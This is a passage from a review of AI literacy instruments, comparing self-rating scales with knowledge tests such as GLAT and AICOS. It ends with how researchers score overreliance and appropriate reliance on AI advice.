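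Some researchers nevertheless treat these statistics as enough. *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Readiness Among Clinical Nurses* interprets a higher AILS total as greater AI literacy. It supports the scale with an alpha of .884 and two statistics that show only whether answers correlate enough to justify a factor analysis.

Lintner's review suggests this is a general problem. The 16 scales mostly did well on factor structure and internal consistency, but researchers had checked few of them for other properties, such as whether people score similarly when they take the scale twice. Nobody had tested any of the 16 for measurement error or cross-cultural validity.

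Measurement error here means how much a person's score changes when their AI literacy hasn't. If AILS totals, which run from 12 to 84, had a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of .83, a typical random change between two occasions would be about 6 points. An employee's rise from 60 to 64 after a training day would therefore not be good evidence that the training worked. Cross-cultural validity means that the items work the same way in translation, so that a 5 in Turkish reflects the same level as a 5 in English. Without it, differences in average ratings between countries may only reflect differences in modesty.

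Lintner also couldn't judge the scales against an accepted standard for AI literacy, because none existed at the start of 2024. Researchers could still compare questionnaires with each other. In the same 149 people, Koch and colleagues found that the AI literacy score from MAILS correlated at .85 with the total from a third self-rating scale, so the two questionnaires measure something similar, which may be confidence.

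### Self-ratings against test scores

A better check is to give the same people a self-rating scale and a knowledge test. Koch and colleagues did this with 120 German-speaking adults in November 2023. They predicted a high correlation because both instruments were meant to measure AI literacy, but found a correlation of .21. They counted the result as support for MAILS because it was positive and statistically significant. But with a large enough sample, almost any positive correlation would meet that standard.

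Among the separate parts of MAILS, ratings of one's knowledge and understanding of AI correlated with the test at .25, and ratings of one's ability to create AI at .02. The highest correlation, .41, was for managing one's emotions while using AI. Koch and colleagues suggest that people who control their emotions learn better in general. That may be right, but they hadn't predicted this correlation, and the scale is hard to interpret if its items about frustration correlate with a knowledge test more strongly than its items about knowledge do.

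Two larger studies compared MAILS with a newer knowledge test, AICOS, and with its short version, AICOS-S. Verí combined all three correlations in a meta-analysis:

| Knowledge test compared with MAILS | People | *r* | 95% interval | Weight in the pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older test | 120 | .21 | .03 to .38 | 4% |
| AICOS | 514 | .04 | −.05 to .13 | 19% |
| AICOS-S | 2,131 | .05 | .01 to .09 | 77% |

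The pooled correlation was .055, with a 95% interval from −.047 to .156. The interval is wide because Verí used a method that accounts for the difficulty of estimating variation between studies from only three of them. A simpler method gave an interval from .018 to .092, which excludes zero. Even .156 would be a weak correlation, so which interval is right hardly matters to anyone who wants to use the ratings.

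Random measurement error doesn't explain the low correlation either. AICOS had a reliability of .83. If MAILS had a reliability of about .80, correcting for error in both would raise the correlation only from .04 to about .05.

Verí lists other weaknesses in the estimate. All three studies come from one research programme, used versions of the same self-rating scale and tested German-speaking adults. Verí found more studies that might have qualified but hadn't finished extracting their numbers. The largest study reports a correlation of .05 with a *p*-value of .11, but with 2,131 people that correlation should have a *p*-value of about .02, and nobody has resolved the discrepancy.

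The discrepancy probably matters less than it seems, because the correlation is close to zero either way. If the *p*-value and the correlation are both right, the calculation can have included only about 1,000 people. If the *p*-value and the sample size are right, the correlation was about .035. A more serious problem is that the evidence comes from one scale and one language group. People in other language groups might judge themselves more accurately, or a different questionnaire might help people do so.

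A different research group found less direct evidence for the same conclusion. Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues (2025), in *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students*, gave 1,465 students in Germany, the UK and the US a knowledge test and an eight-item rating of their confidence with AI. German students tended to score higher on the test, but American students rated themselves higher. The German sample had more engineering students, which may explain its better test results. But engineers would presumably also feel more confident about AI, which makes the lower German ratings more surprising.

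### When both measures cover the same topics

Someone could argue that these comparisons are unfair to the self-ratings, because MAILS includes using AI in everyday life, while the tests mostly measure what people know about it. A person could correctly rate herself as good at using AI and still do badly on questions about machine learning.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, reduced this problem by writing a test and a questionnaire around the same four topics: concepts, use, evaluation and ethics. Their participants were 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. Many test questions described a practical situation. In one, teachers chose which classroom task suited a chatbot set to a high "temperature", which makes its answers more varied. The right answer was brainstorming new designs for a game character.

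Both instruments passed the usual checks. After Zhang and colleagues removed weak items, the factor models fitted acceptably, and the alphas were .85 for the test and .89 for the questionnaire. Yet the correlations between the two were low:

| Self-rating | Test: conceptual understanding | Test: evaluating what AI can do | Test: practical and ethical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | .24 | .14 | .14 |
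| Use | .18 | .10 | .10 |
| Evaluation | .17 | .10 | .07 |
| Ethics | .23 | .17 | .11 |

If teachers knew their own strengths, each self-rating would correlate most strongly with the part of the test on the same topic, but only the rating for concepts does. Ratings for use correlate at .10 with the questions on practical and ethical use, and at .18 with those on conceptual understanding. Ratings for ethics also correlate more strongly with the conceptual questions. The ratings seem to contain a little information about how much a teacher knows in general and almost none about which topics she knows best. Some parts of the test had modest reliability, but correcting for that would raise even the highest correlation, .24, only to about .3.

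As a check, Verí averaged the twelve correlations, which gave .146, and pooled that average with the three earlier studies. The pooled correlation rose to .079, with an interval from −.025 to .181. This figure mixes different kinds of comparison, since the .146 is an average across topics and the earlier results are correlations between total scores.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the teachers into six groups by their scores on both measures. One group of 43 teachers rated themselves high but scored lower on the test, and another group of 59 rated themselves low but scored near the test average. Zhang and colleagues call these patterns overestimation and underestimation. The mismatch was smaller in the other four groups, which had 186 teachers in total.

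These labels are relative. Zhang and colleagues put all the scores on a common scale before grouping the teachers, so a teacher who "overestimates" ranks higher among the teachers on the questionnaire than on the test. She may not have believed anything false about herself. Groups like these will also appear whenever two measures are weakly related. With a correlation of .15, about 45% of people fall in the top half on one measure and the bottom half on the other. The groups are therefore another description of the low correlation and don't show that distinct types of teacher need different training.

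The study doesn't settle whether learning about AI helps people judge themselves more accurately, because its results and discussion contradict each other. The results section reports overestimation only among teachers who had previously learned about AI, but the discussion describes their overestimation as milder than that of teachers who hadn't.

### What the ratings can be used for

Carolus and colleagues accept that tests tend to be more objective than self-ratings and that observing behaviour tends to be more valid, but they argue that people's beliefs about their abilities matter in themselves. According to the theory of planned behaviour, people form an intention to do something partly because they think they can do it. A clerk who doubts that she can handle a chatbot may never open one, even if she would have used it well. On this view, a self-rating scale measures confidence, which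 helps determine who uses AI.

The data suggest that the scores reflect confidence and experience with AI more than skill. In Carolus and colleagues' model, the AI literacy factor correlated at .93 with confidence in solving problems and keeping up with AI, so people hardly distinguished between the two. In Koch and colleagues' sample of 120, the AI literacy score correlated at .49 with how often people said they had used AI, so it accounted for about 24% of the differences in reported use, compared with 4% of the differences in test scores.

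That doesn't show that confidence leads people to use AI. Koch and colleagues asked people about their past use, so the use may have come before the confidence, or people may have exaggerated both. The surveys on financial literacy have the same problem. Researchers could use usage logs to check whether people who rate themselves highly in January use AI more in March.

Using AI more doesn't necessarily mean using it more safely, however, and some MAILS items can even raise the scores of people who rely on AI inappropriately. One part of the scale gives a higher score to people who say they don't let AI influence their everyday decisions. Someone who rejected all AI advice, including much that was right, could truthfully give herself 10 out of 10 on this part. Koch and colleagues write that the predictive validity of MAILS still has to be demonstrated, and that researchers have yet to test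 whether high scorers are better suited to interacting with AI.

Self-rating scales are still useful for measuring confidence. A company introducing an AI tool could use one to find out which departments feel unprepared, and a researcher could use one to study why some people take up AI and others don't. Given alongside a knowledge test, a scale can also reveal large gaps between what people think they know and what they actually know, though small gaps are not very informative.

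The scales are a poor basis for choosing between job applicants, who have a reason to rate themselves highly, or for excusing confident staff from training. They also can't show that a course worked. People who learn a lot from a course may rate themselves lower afterwards because they now see how much they had been missing, while a flattering course could raise people's ratings without teaching them much.

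Questions about habits may predict appropriate reliance better than questions about ability. Verí describes the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, a 13-item questionnaire partly about whether people verify what an AI tells them. Scores on the scale predicted how accurately people judged claims in a fact-checking task with a chatbot. People may find it easier to remember whether they usually check an answer than to judge how good they are at spotting a false one.

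## Tests of what people know about AI

Knowledge tests score correct answers rather than confidence, so they avoid the main weakness of self-ratings. But whether the scores are evidence of safer use depends on what the questions cover. They may cover both what a "token" is and the need to check a summary against its source, but only knowing the second is likely to help someone when a chatbot invents a council report.

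### The main tests

AILIT is one of the earlier tests for adults. Marie Hornberger and colleagues developed it in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and tried it on 1,286 students in Germany. It follows Long and Magerko's list of competencies. Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues describe the current version and a ten-question short form in *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)*. The full version has 27 multiple-choice questions and one in which students put the steps of supervised learning (training a system on labelled examples) in order.

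In *GLAT*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) wrote a test specifically about generative AI, which produces text, images or other media. They tested 25 multiple-choice questions with 200 students, dropped five that did little to separate strong students from weak ones, and gave the remaining 20 to another 355 students.

AICOS is a broader test. To build it, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, collected 282 questions, mostly from earlier tests and online courses. They cut these to 107, gave those to 514 German adults and kept 51, nine of which are about generative AI. AICOS-S is a later version with 12 questions.

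| Test | Questions | People | Cronbach's alpha | Main comparison with another measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILIT | 28 | 1,465 students | .74 | Students with AI courses or technical subjects scored higher |
| AILIT-S | 10 | The same students | .61 | Full AILIT, *r* = .91 |
| GLAT | 20 | 355 students | .80 | Performance on a task with a chatbot |
| AICOS | 51 | 514 adults | .83 | Computer science quiz, *r* = .42 |
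| AICOS-S | 12 | 2,131 adults | .71 | Another knowledge test, *r* = .59 |

The correlation of .91 is less impressive than it looks, because the ten questions of AILIT-S are also in the full test.

Hornberger and colleagues recommend the short form only for comparing groups, and the full test for decisions about individuals, such as certification. But the full test's reliability of .74 is modest for decisions about individuals. The typical error in a person's score is √(1 − .74), or about half a standard deviation. About one person in three would score at least that far from their true level, with errors equally likely in either direction.

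AICOS-S has norms, which show how a person's score compares with other people's. According to Verí, the median among German-speaking adults is 8 out of 12, and scores of 4 and 11 mark roughly the bottom and top 15%. An employer could use these norms to tell whether an applicant knows more about AI than most people, but not whether she knows enough. If most people accept invented sources, someone can score well above the median and still accept them.

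SAIL4ALL divides the subject into four themes, and people either mark statements true or false or rate them on a scale. In the true-or-false version, a blind guess is right half the time. People who tend to answer "false" when unsure can also appear to know more than they do, as some did on the financial question about stocks and funds. Verí notes that the answers don't reflect a single ability, so researchers shouldn't combine them into one score.

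In *Measuring different types and domains of AI knowledge*, Klein-Avraham, Ston and colleagues (2026) gave 26 questions to 800 adult internet users in Israel. They distinguish three types of knowledge: what AI is and where people encounter it, how it operates and how to use it, and "epistemic knowledge" of how AI outputs come about and what characterises them. Each type can concern the technology, its users or society. Epistemic knowledge seems closest to what a person needs to decide whether to believe an AI's answer.

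### What people have to do to answer

GLAT's questions are public, so we can examine what they require. In one, people choose the meaning of "token" in the context of a language model, which is a unit of text, such as a word or part of a word, that the model processes. To answer correctly, they need to remember the term or rule out the other options, which are about user identifiers, security and rewards. In the first sample, 57% answered correctly. Someone could use chatbots carefully without needing to know the term.

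A second question is much closer to the office worker's situation. In it, an AI tool has summarised a research paper and reports a link between screen time and children's attention spans. People choose whether to accept the summary, ask the AI for more detail, compare the summary with the paper, or get a second summary from another AI tool. Comparing it with the paper is clearly the best answer, and 72% chose it.

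But answering this question is much easier than checking a summary. The right action is already on the page, next to three worse ones, and choosing it takes no time. The test-taker doesn't have to think of checking, find the paper, or work out whether the summary misrepresents it. The office worker would very probably have answered correctly even on the day she pasted an invented report into her application.

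A third question is about how students should treat information from a language model when they write an assignment. Two of the four options recommend checking the information. One describes the model as generally more trustworthy than internet sources, and the other as not necessarily more trustworthy. The latter is evidently the intended answer. Students who choose either option would check the information, so the mark depends on whether they think models are generally more trustworthy than internet sources, and whether that is true depends on the model and the sources.

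Jin and colleagues class only four of the 20 questions as about evaluating or creating content, so a student could get all four wrong and still score 80%. Of the rest, eight are about concepts and terms, three about applying AI and five about ethics. None of the questions contains both an AI answer and the material needed to check whether it is wrong.

Knowledge of how the technology works could still help indirectly. Only 27% of the first sample correctly answered that a large language model generates text by predicting the next word from the words before it. One wrong option was that it analyses and summarises large volumes of web content, and a person who believes that has a reason to think that a report the model cites exists.

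The two results together show that people can know what to do without knowing why. Since 72% chose the right next step for the research summary and only 27% knew how a language model generates text, at least 45% got the first question right and the second wrong. These people already knew they should check the summary, though teaching them about word prediction might make them more likely to do it.

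The ethics questions test a mix of knowledge and political opinion. One is about how AI that screens job applications may repeat biases in past hiring decisions, which is useful to know for anyone who has to accept or reject its recommendations. Another is about whether we should restrict what generative AI can produce. The intended answer is evidently yes, to prevent harmful or misleading content, and someone who thinks restrictions would hold back innovation gets no mark, even though well-informed people can disagree about this.

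AILIT focuses even more on the technology. Thirteen of its 28 questions are about how AI works and eight are about what AI is, including the difference between narrow and general AI. Only two are about what AI does better or worse than people. Verí compared the content of the main instruments and concluded that GLAT and the test by Klein-Avraham and colleagues touch on reliance, while AILIT, AICOS and SAIL4ALL don't cover it. None of these tests measures what people do with AI advice.

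### Difficulty and discrimination

Test developers usually choose questions with the help of item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate how likely a person of a given ability is to answer a given question correctly. GLAT's developers chose the two-parameter model, in which this probability is:

*P*(*θ*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the person's ability, on a scale where 0 is average and 1 is about one standard deviation above average. The difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, *a*, is how steeply that chance rises with ability near *b*. Researchers also use "discrimination" in a different sense, for how well a person tells wrong AI output from right output.

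Markus and colleagues published these values for every AICOS question. Their model has a third parameter for guessing, but they estimated it as zero for the two questions below, which leaves the two-parameter formula. The first question has a discrimination of 1.63 and a difficulty of −0.65. For a person of average ability, *a*(*θ* − *b*) is 1.63 × 0.65, or about 1.06, and the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + *e*^−1.06), or about 74%. The table gives the results of the same calculation for people one standard deviation below and above average.

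| Question | *a* | *b* | Below average (*θ* = −1) | Average (*θ* = 0) | Above average (*θ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA26 | 1.63 | −0.65 | 36% | 74% | 94% |
| UA18 | 0.37 | −0.25 | 43% | 52% | 61% |

A correct answer to UA26 is fairly good evidence that someone knows more than a person who got it wrong, but a correct answer to UA18 is much weaker evidence. People well below average get UA18 right 43% of the time, and people well above average only 61%.

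Developers can also use the model to find the ability level at which a test is most precise. GLAT is most precise for people about 0.8 standard deviations below average. A university could therefore use it to find students who need basic teaching, but it is less suited to identifying people who know enough to work with AI unsupervised.

The model estimates *θ* only from people's answers, as factor analysis does with self-ratings, so *θ* is whatever helps people get these questions right. It may include careful reading and skill at ruling out implausible options. In the AICOS sample, people with a degree averaged 31.0 out of 51 and people without one averaged 26.9, and scores correlated at .31 with level of education. Education could therefore confound any study that compares AICOS scores with the errors people catch.

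### What the scores predict

The best way to find out what *θ* predicts is to compare it with what people do outside the test. Markus and colleagues compared AICOS scores with results on five multiple-choice questions, which they based on past computer science and data science exams and gave at the end of the same session. The correlation was .42, which the study counts as predictive validity. This is evidence that people who know more about AI also tend to know more about computing, but the quiz didn't involve judging AI answers.

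AICOS scores also correlated with scores on twelve other knowledge questions, but Markus and colleagues took those twelve from two tests that were also sources of AICOS questions, so the two sets already had much in common.

GLAT has better evidence because Jin and colleagues looked at what people could do with a chatbot. They recruited 83 students with backgrounds in medicine, nursing or healthcare, who first took GLAT, rated their own ability with ChatGPT on a questionnaire, and took a short chart-reading test.

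They then looked at a bar chart, a network diagram and a map of a hospital ward, which showed how a team had behaved in a simulated healthcare exercise. The students wrote about 100 words on how two nurses had managed their main patient while attending to other beds, and answered six multiple-choice questions about the data, such as what the nurses had spent most time on. Finally, they did the same kind of task with new data and the help of a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could look up background information about the charts.

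Jin and colleagues used all four earlier scores together to predict performance with the chatbot:

| Predictor | Standardised coefficient | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Test of reading charts | .322 | .004 |
| GLAT | .220 | .040 |
| Performance without the chatbot | .098 | .367 |
| Self-rated ability with ChatGPT | −.159 | .118 |

The four predictors explained 32% of the variance in performance. Among students who were equal on the other three predictors, those who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did about 0.22 standard deviations better with the chatbot. Students who rated themselves higher did slightly worse, but that result could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence that testing people's AI literacy is better than asking them to rate it.

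We calculate from the published statistics that GLAT added about 4 percentage points of explained variance, and the chart-reading test about 8, when each was added to a model containing the other scores. Knowing about charts was therefore more useful for this task than knowing about AI, as one would expect. The GLAT result is imprecise, since the 95% interval for its coefficient runs from about .01 to .43.

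Students' performance without the chatbot predicted surprisingly little about their performance with it, even though they did nearly the same task minutes later. The chatbot may have helped weaker students catch up. Or the task may have been too short to measure performance reliably, in which case the true relationship with GLAT could be stronger than the study found.

Jin and colleagues' data do not establish their claim that improving this kind of literacy has a "direct effect" on how well people work with AI tools. They measured everything in one study, without teaching participants anything. General reasoning ability could raise both GLAT scores and task performance, and a brief test of reading charts would control for only part of that ability.

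### Why a good result isn't appropriate reliance

Even if GLAT knowledge did cause better performance, the students might not have been relying on the chatbot appropriately. Suppose the chatbot answers all six questions and gets five right. One student copies all six answers without reading them. Another checks each answer and corrects the wrong one, but also changes a right one to a wrong one. Both score 5, but the first overrelied once and would have accepted any answer, while the second underrelied once and caught the chatbot's only error.

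To tell these students apart, a researcher would need to know what the chatbot told them on each question, whether it was right, and what they did with the answer. A total score for the task includes none of this. Copying also earns a higher score as chatbots improve, and a student with a perfect chatbot can get full marks without using any judgement.

Students who scored high on GLAT may have done better because they asked the chatbot clearer questions or gave it more context. Most definitions of AI literacy include these skills, but a person can have them without being better at noticing when the chatbot is wrong.

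### Knowledge and lower trust

Klein-Avraham and colleagues found that the relationship between knowledge about AI and trust in generative AI came from two parts of their test, epistemic knowledge and knowledge about society. Verí reports that people who knew more in these areas trusted generative AI less.

This could be good news, since someone who understands how AI outputs come about has reasons to doubt some of them. But lower trust is only better trust if people lower it in the right places. Imagine two people who use an assistant that gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Both used to accept everything, so they handled 90 of the 100 answers correctly. Both then learn about AI's weaknesses and trust it less:

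| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, both people | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| After, rejects 20 answers at random | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| After, rejects 12 doubtful answers | 86 | 8 | 94 |

Both people would report lower trust on a questionnaire, and the one who handles the answers worse might well report the bigger drop. Even rejecting answers at random might be worthwhile if accepting a single error could do great harm, but it wouldn't show that the person could tell which answers were wrong.

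The survey also can't show that knowledge came before distrust. People who already distrust AI may read more about its faults. They may also do better on questions about society if the right answers tend to mention harms, as in GLAT's question about restrictions. In that case, the test would partly measure the distrust it correlates with.

### Answers that go out of date

Knowing what current systems get wrong would help people most in judging an output, but these weaknesses change quickly. In one GLAT question, people decide whether a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest financial market trends accurately in real time. The intended answer is evidently "true", because the model's training data stop at a certain date. That answer made sense for a model working from its training data alone. A chatbot that searches the web can now find today's prices, so a well-informed person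 could lose the mark by answering "false" with good reason.

Another GLAT question undermines this answer, because it awards a mark for knowing that retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, can give the model real-time data.

Other questions have not become outdated. In one, people must say which feature of a video of a public figure confirms that AI did not generate it: a familiar voice, a professional look or smooth transitions. The best answer is none of these, which has become more clearly correct as AI-generated video has improved.

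The German version of AILIT dates from 2022. Before giving the test to students in three countries in December 2023, Hornberger and colleagues reworded 12 of its 30 questions to make them less sensitive to technological change. They argue that the test should stay relevant because it focuses on fundamental ideas, such as the principles of machine learning, rather than particular applications.

AI literacy tests should probably favor knowledge that stays true, but developers who want a test to last will tend to choose questions that are less useful for judging an AI's answers. Knowing the difference between training data and test data is of little help to someone wondering whether a report cited by an AI exists, although that difference will be the same in ten years. Advice about which kinds of claim to check would help that person more, but it might be wrong by next year.

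Test developers could instead keep replacing questions, as Markus and colleagues suggest for AICOS. But the norms for AICOS-S describe how people did on its current 12 questions. If the developers replaced three of them, a score of 8 might no longer be the median, and they would have to test a new sample before anyone could compare scores again.

Finney, Mehou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy of Incoming American College Students*, gave GLAT to 6,746 new students at two American universities. Staff at one of them, Auburn University, added three questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks with less human direction, because they expected students to encounter such systems more often during college. They also added three questions about when and how to use AI, including how to recognise when relying on it too much is hindering learning, because they thought GLAT covered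 this too little.

### Taking the test with a chatbot open

The Auburn students took GLAT online and unsupervised before they arrived on campus, so any of them could have pasted the questions into a chatbot. They answered 63% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 54% at James Madison University. Finney and colleagues conclude that AI literacy was low at both universities.

The best evidence of how much this matters would be current chatbots' scores on each test. Even without those scores, there is good reason to expect chatbots to do almost perfectly. The questions are short, text-only and multiple-choice, they cover a subject that chatbots often explain, and today's models answer much harder exam questions. Models may also have seen the questions in training, because GLAT's questions and answers are in the published paper and the Education University of Hong Kong (EdUHK) offers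 a public version on its *Self-Test for AI Literacy* web page. Chatbots might lose marks mainly where the official answer is out of date.

A little copying changes a group's average only slightly. If one student in ten used a chatbot that got everything right, an average of 60% would rise to 64%. The Auburn students also had little reason to cheat, because they knew the result wouldn't affect their grades. Their average suggests that most of them didn't cheat, or at least not on every question.

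Cheating is a much bigger problem when a test is used to assess individuals. An applicant who needs a high score to get a job has a strong incentive to copy answers, and her 20 out of 20 would look the same as an expert's. Markus and colleagues asked people not to use aids and recorded when they left the browser tab during the test, which would catch some people but not someone using a chatbot on her phone. An employer who wants to know what an applicant knows about AI would have to test her in a supervised room.

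## What appropriate reliance is and how it is scored

To find out whether AI literacy scores predict safer use of AI, researchers also need to score what people do with AI advice. Most try to measure appropriate reliance. They calculate it in several ways, and the same behaviour can look careful by one formula and careless by another.

### Trust and reliance

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace the distinction between overreliance and underreliance to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who described the corresponding problems of misuse and disuse of automation. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, add that people who misuse automation inadvertently violate some assumption it depends on, while people who disuse it reject what it can do. For example, a driver who follows a satnav into a road that closed last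 week has misused it by assuming that its map is up to date. A driver who ignores its correct directions and sits in traffic has disused it.

Both failures are behaviors, which researchers distinguish from trust, an attitude. Lee and See define trust as the expectation that something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could lose by it. Reliance is what you then do. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but follow the advice because it is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but see that one recommendation is wrong. A questionnaire about trust would therefore be a poor substitute for recording which advice people took.

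People often can't work out how a system will behave, so trust guides how much they rely on it, as Lee and See point out. Ideally that trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is. Suppose an accountant knows that a chatbot gets 95% of questions about tax rates right, but only 60% of questions about recent court rulings, and trusts it accordingly. Her trust is well calibrated, and she knows to check the answers about rulings most carefully, but she may have no idea which of them are wrong. To rely on the chatbot appropriately, she also has to decide correctly whether to accept each answer.

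Sometimes nobody can tell which of an AI's answers are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all of an AI's errors are random, the best policy is to follow it every time if it is more accurate than you are, and never if it is less accurate. Someone who follows a more accurate AI in this way will accept all of its wrong answers. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score is a theoretical goal that people will probably never reach.

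### Three hard cases

Suppose a clerk accepts a correct figure from a chatbot because the reply sounds confident and has neat headings. The usual definition counts this as appropriate reliance because she accepted correct advice, but she would have accepted a wrong figure presented the same way. A single decision can't reveal this, so a researcher has to include wrong answers that sound just as confident, or record whether she checked. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how people verify answers, because someone who relies heavily on an AI and rarely checks its answers may be overrelying even when the usual measures look good.

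On most real questions, a person can reject an AI's wrong answer and still give a wrong answer of their own. This can't happen on a yes-or-no question, where rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. In *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026) asked students to predict what short computer programs would output, with an AI assistant's suggestions beside them. Students who rejected a wrong suggestion got credit for appropriate reliance even if their own prediction was also wrong, and the study scored the accuracy of their final answers separately.

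That is a reasonable solution, because noticing an error and being able to correct it are different abilities. An editor who deletes an invented source has prevented some harm even if she can't find a real one. The choice made little difference in this study, where students relied appropriately on 61.77% of the problems and answered 61.21% correctly. If the whole gap comes from students who rejected a wrong suggestion and then gave a wrong answer of their own, about one in eleven rejections of wrong suggestions ended that way.

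It can be sensible to skip checking a chatbot's answer, even if the answer turns out to be wrong. Someone asks a chatbot when a nearby café closes. Checking the café's website would take two minutes, and a wasted walk would take ten. If the chatbot gets such questions wrong one time in twenty, skipping the check wastes half a minute on average, which is less than the check would take. Skipping it would be reckless if the question were about a dose of medicine. A scorer who looks only at the outcome will record overreliance when the chatbot is wrong about the café, even though skipping the check was reasonable.

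Peh and colleagues handle this case by defining overreliance as being too ready, given the stakes, to accept advice. This definition describes good judgement better but is harder to score, because the researcher must decide how bad each kind of mistake would be. Most experiments avoid this by treating all mistakes as equally serious, so their scores can't distinguish people who check when a mistake would be serious from people who check at random.

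### Counting acceptances and rejections

The simplest scores need only a list of which advice was right and which of it the person accepted:

- **Overreliance rate** = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice
- **Underreliance rate** = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice
- **Appropriate reliance** = (right advice accepted + wrong advice rejected) ÷ all advice

The overreliance and underreliance rates have different denominators, so their sum isn't useful. A person who accepts 90% of the wrong advice and rejects 90% of the right advice has a rate of 90% on both.

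The formulas also assume that each piece of advice is either right or wrong and that people either accept or reject it. Lee and See noted in 2004 that reliance on automation is often a matter of degree, and chatbots make this problem worse. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a user who finds a chatbot's argument convincing but doesn't follow its recommendation, which makes it unclear whether the user relied on the chatbot. They propose measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final version, for example by counting edits.

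That would show how much people rely on a chatbot, but not whether they should, since copying a faultless paragraph word for word is fine. For factual answers, a researcher could instead split the reply into separate claims and score each one. The answer the office worker pasted into her funding application made at least two claims, one about the number of households and one that the council report existed. Advice about careers or relationships may have no right answer to score against.

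### What the person would have answered anyway

Schemmer and colleagues object that simple counts mix advice that changed someone's mind with advice that merely confirmed it. A doctor who has already decided that a mole is harmless, and then hears the same from an AI, hasn't shown any skill in judging AI advice. They therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice, and then let them revise their answer. They score only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed and one of them was right:

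- **Relative AI reliance** = wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
- **Relative self-reliance** = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect decision-maker would score 1 on each. A made-up person who answers 20 questions shows how these measures differ from the simple counts:

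| First answer | AI advice | Questions | What she did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 10 | Kept her answer on all 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | Changed to the AI's answer on 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | Kept her answer on 3, took the AI's on 1 |
| Wrong, same as the AI's | Wrong | 1 | Kept her answer |

By the simple counts, she accepted 12 of the 15 correct pieces of advice, so her underreliance rate is only 20%. But her initial answer already matched the advice in 10 of those 12 cases. She switched to the correct advice in only two of the five cases where it contradicted her, so her relative AI reliance is 40%. Her relative self-reliance is 75% because she kept three of the four correct answers that the AI's advice contradicted.

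Her overreliance rate is 40% by the simple count, since she ended up with the AI's wrong answer on two of the five questions it got wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines overreliance as the number of right answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. By that formula, her rate is one in nine, or 11%. Overreliance rates from two studies can be compared directly only if both studies used the same formula.

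Of the 22 studies in the review, ten followed the older approach, which looks at whether people end up accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and ten used the measures from Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues, in which changing a wrong answer to match right advice counts as "beneficial over-reliance", though in most other studies it would be a clear example of appropriate reliance.

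People who record an answer before seeing the AI's advice may then defend that answer. The procedure also differs from ordinary use, where people often ask a chatbot before they have formed any view. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements on topics from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice in only 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. These figures suggest that people hold too firmly to their own answers, whereas the students in Pitts and colleagues' study, who saw the AI's suggestion together with the problem, seemed to accept it too readily. The tasks and AI systems also differed, so the timing of the advice may explain only part of the contrast.

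The two relative measures also have to be read together. In the experiment that introduced them, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who got advice without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 29.59% and a relative self-reliance of 71.87%. This means they switched from a wrong answer to right advice 30% of the time, and from a right answer to wrong advice 28% of the time. These rates are so close that there is hardly any sign people could tell right advice from wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.87% to show that they could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. With explanations, people switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, which suggests a modest ability to tell the difference.

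When the answer is a number, researchers often use the **weight of advice**, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the office worker had first guessed that 400 households lacked broadband, the chatbot had said 1,000, and she had settled on 850, the weight of advice would be 450 ÷ 600, or .75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it completely. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction the other way up, which would give 1.33 here.) The measure captures partial reliance, which simple counts can't, but it doesn't reflect whether the advice was good. The weight would be .75 whether the true number was 500, in which case her error grew from 100 to 350, or 900, in which case it shrank from 500 to 50.

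### Judging decisions by what people could have known

All these scores judge a decision by how it turned out. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely each answer is to be right. Even this decision-maker sometimes accepts wrong advice because the evidence favoured it at the time, and that doesn't count as a mistake.

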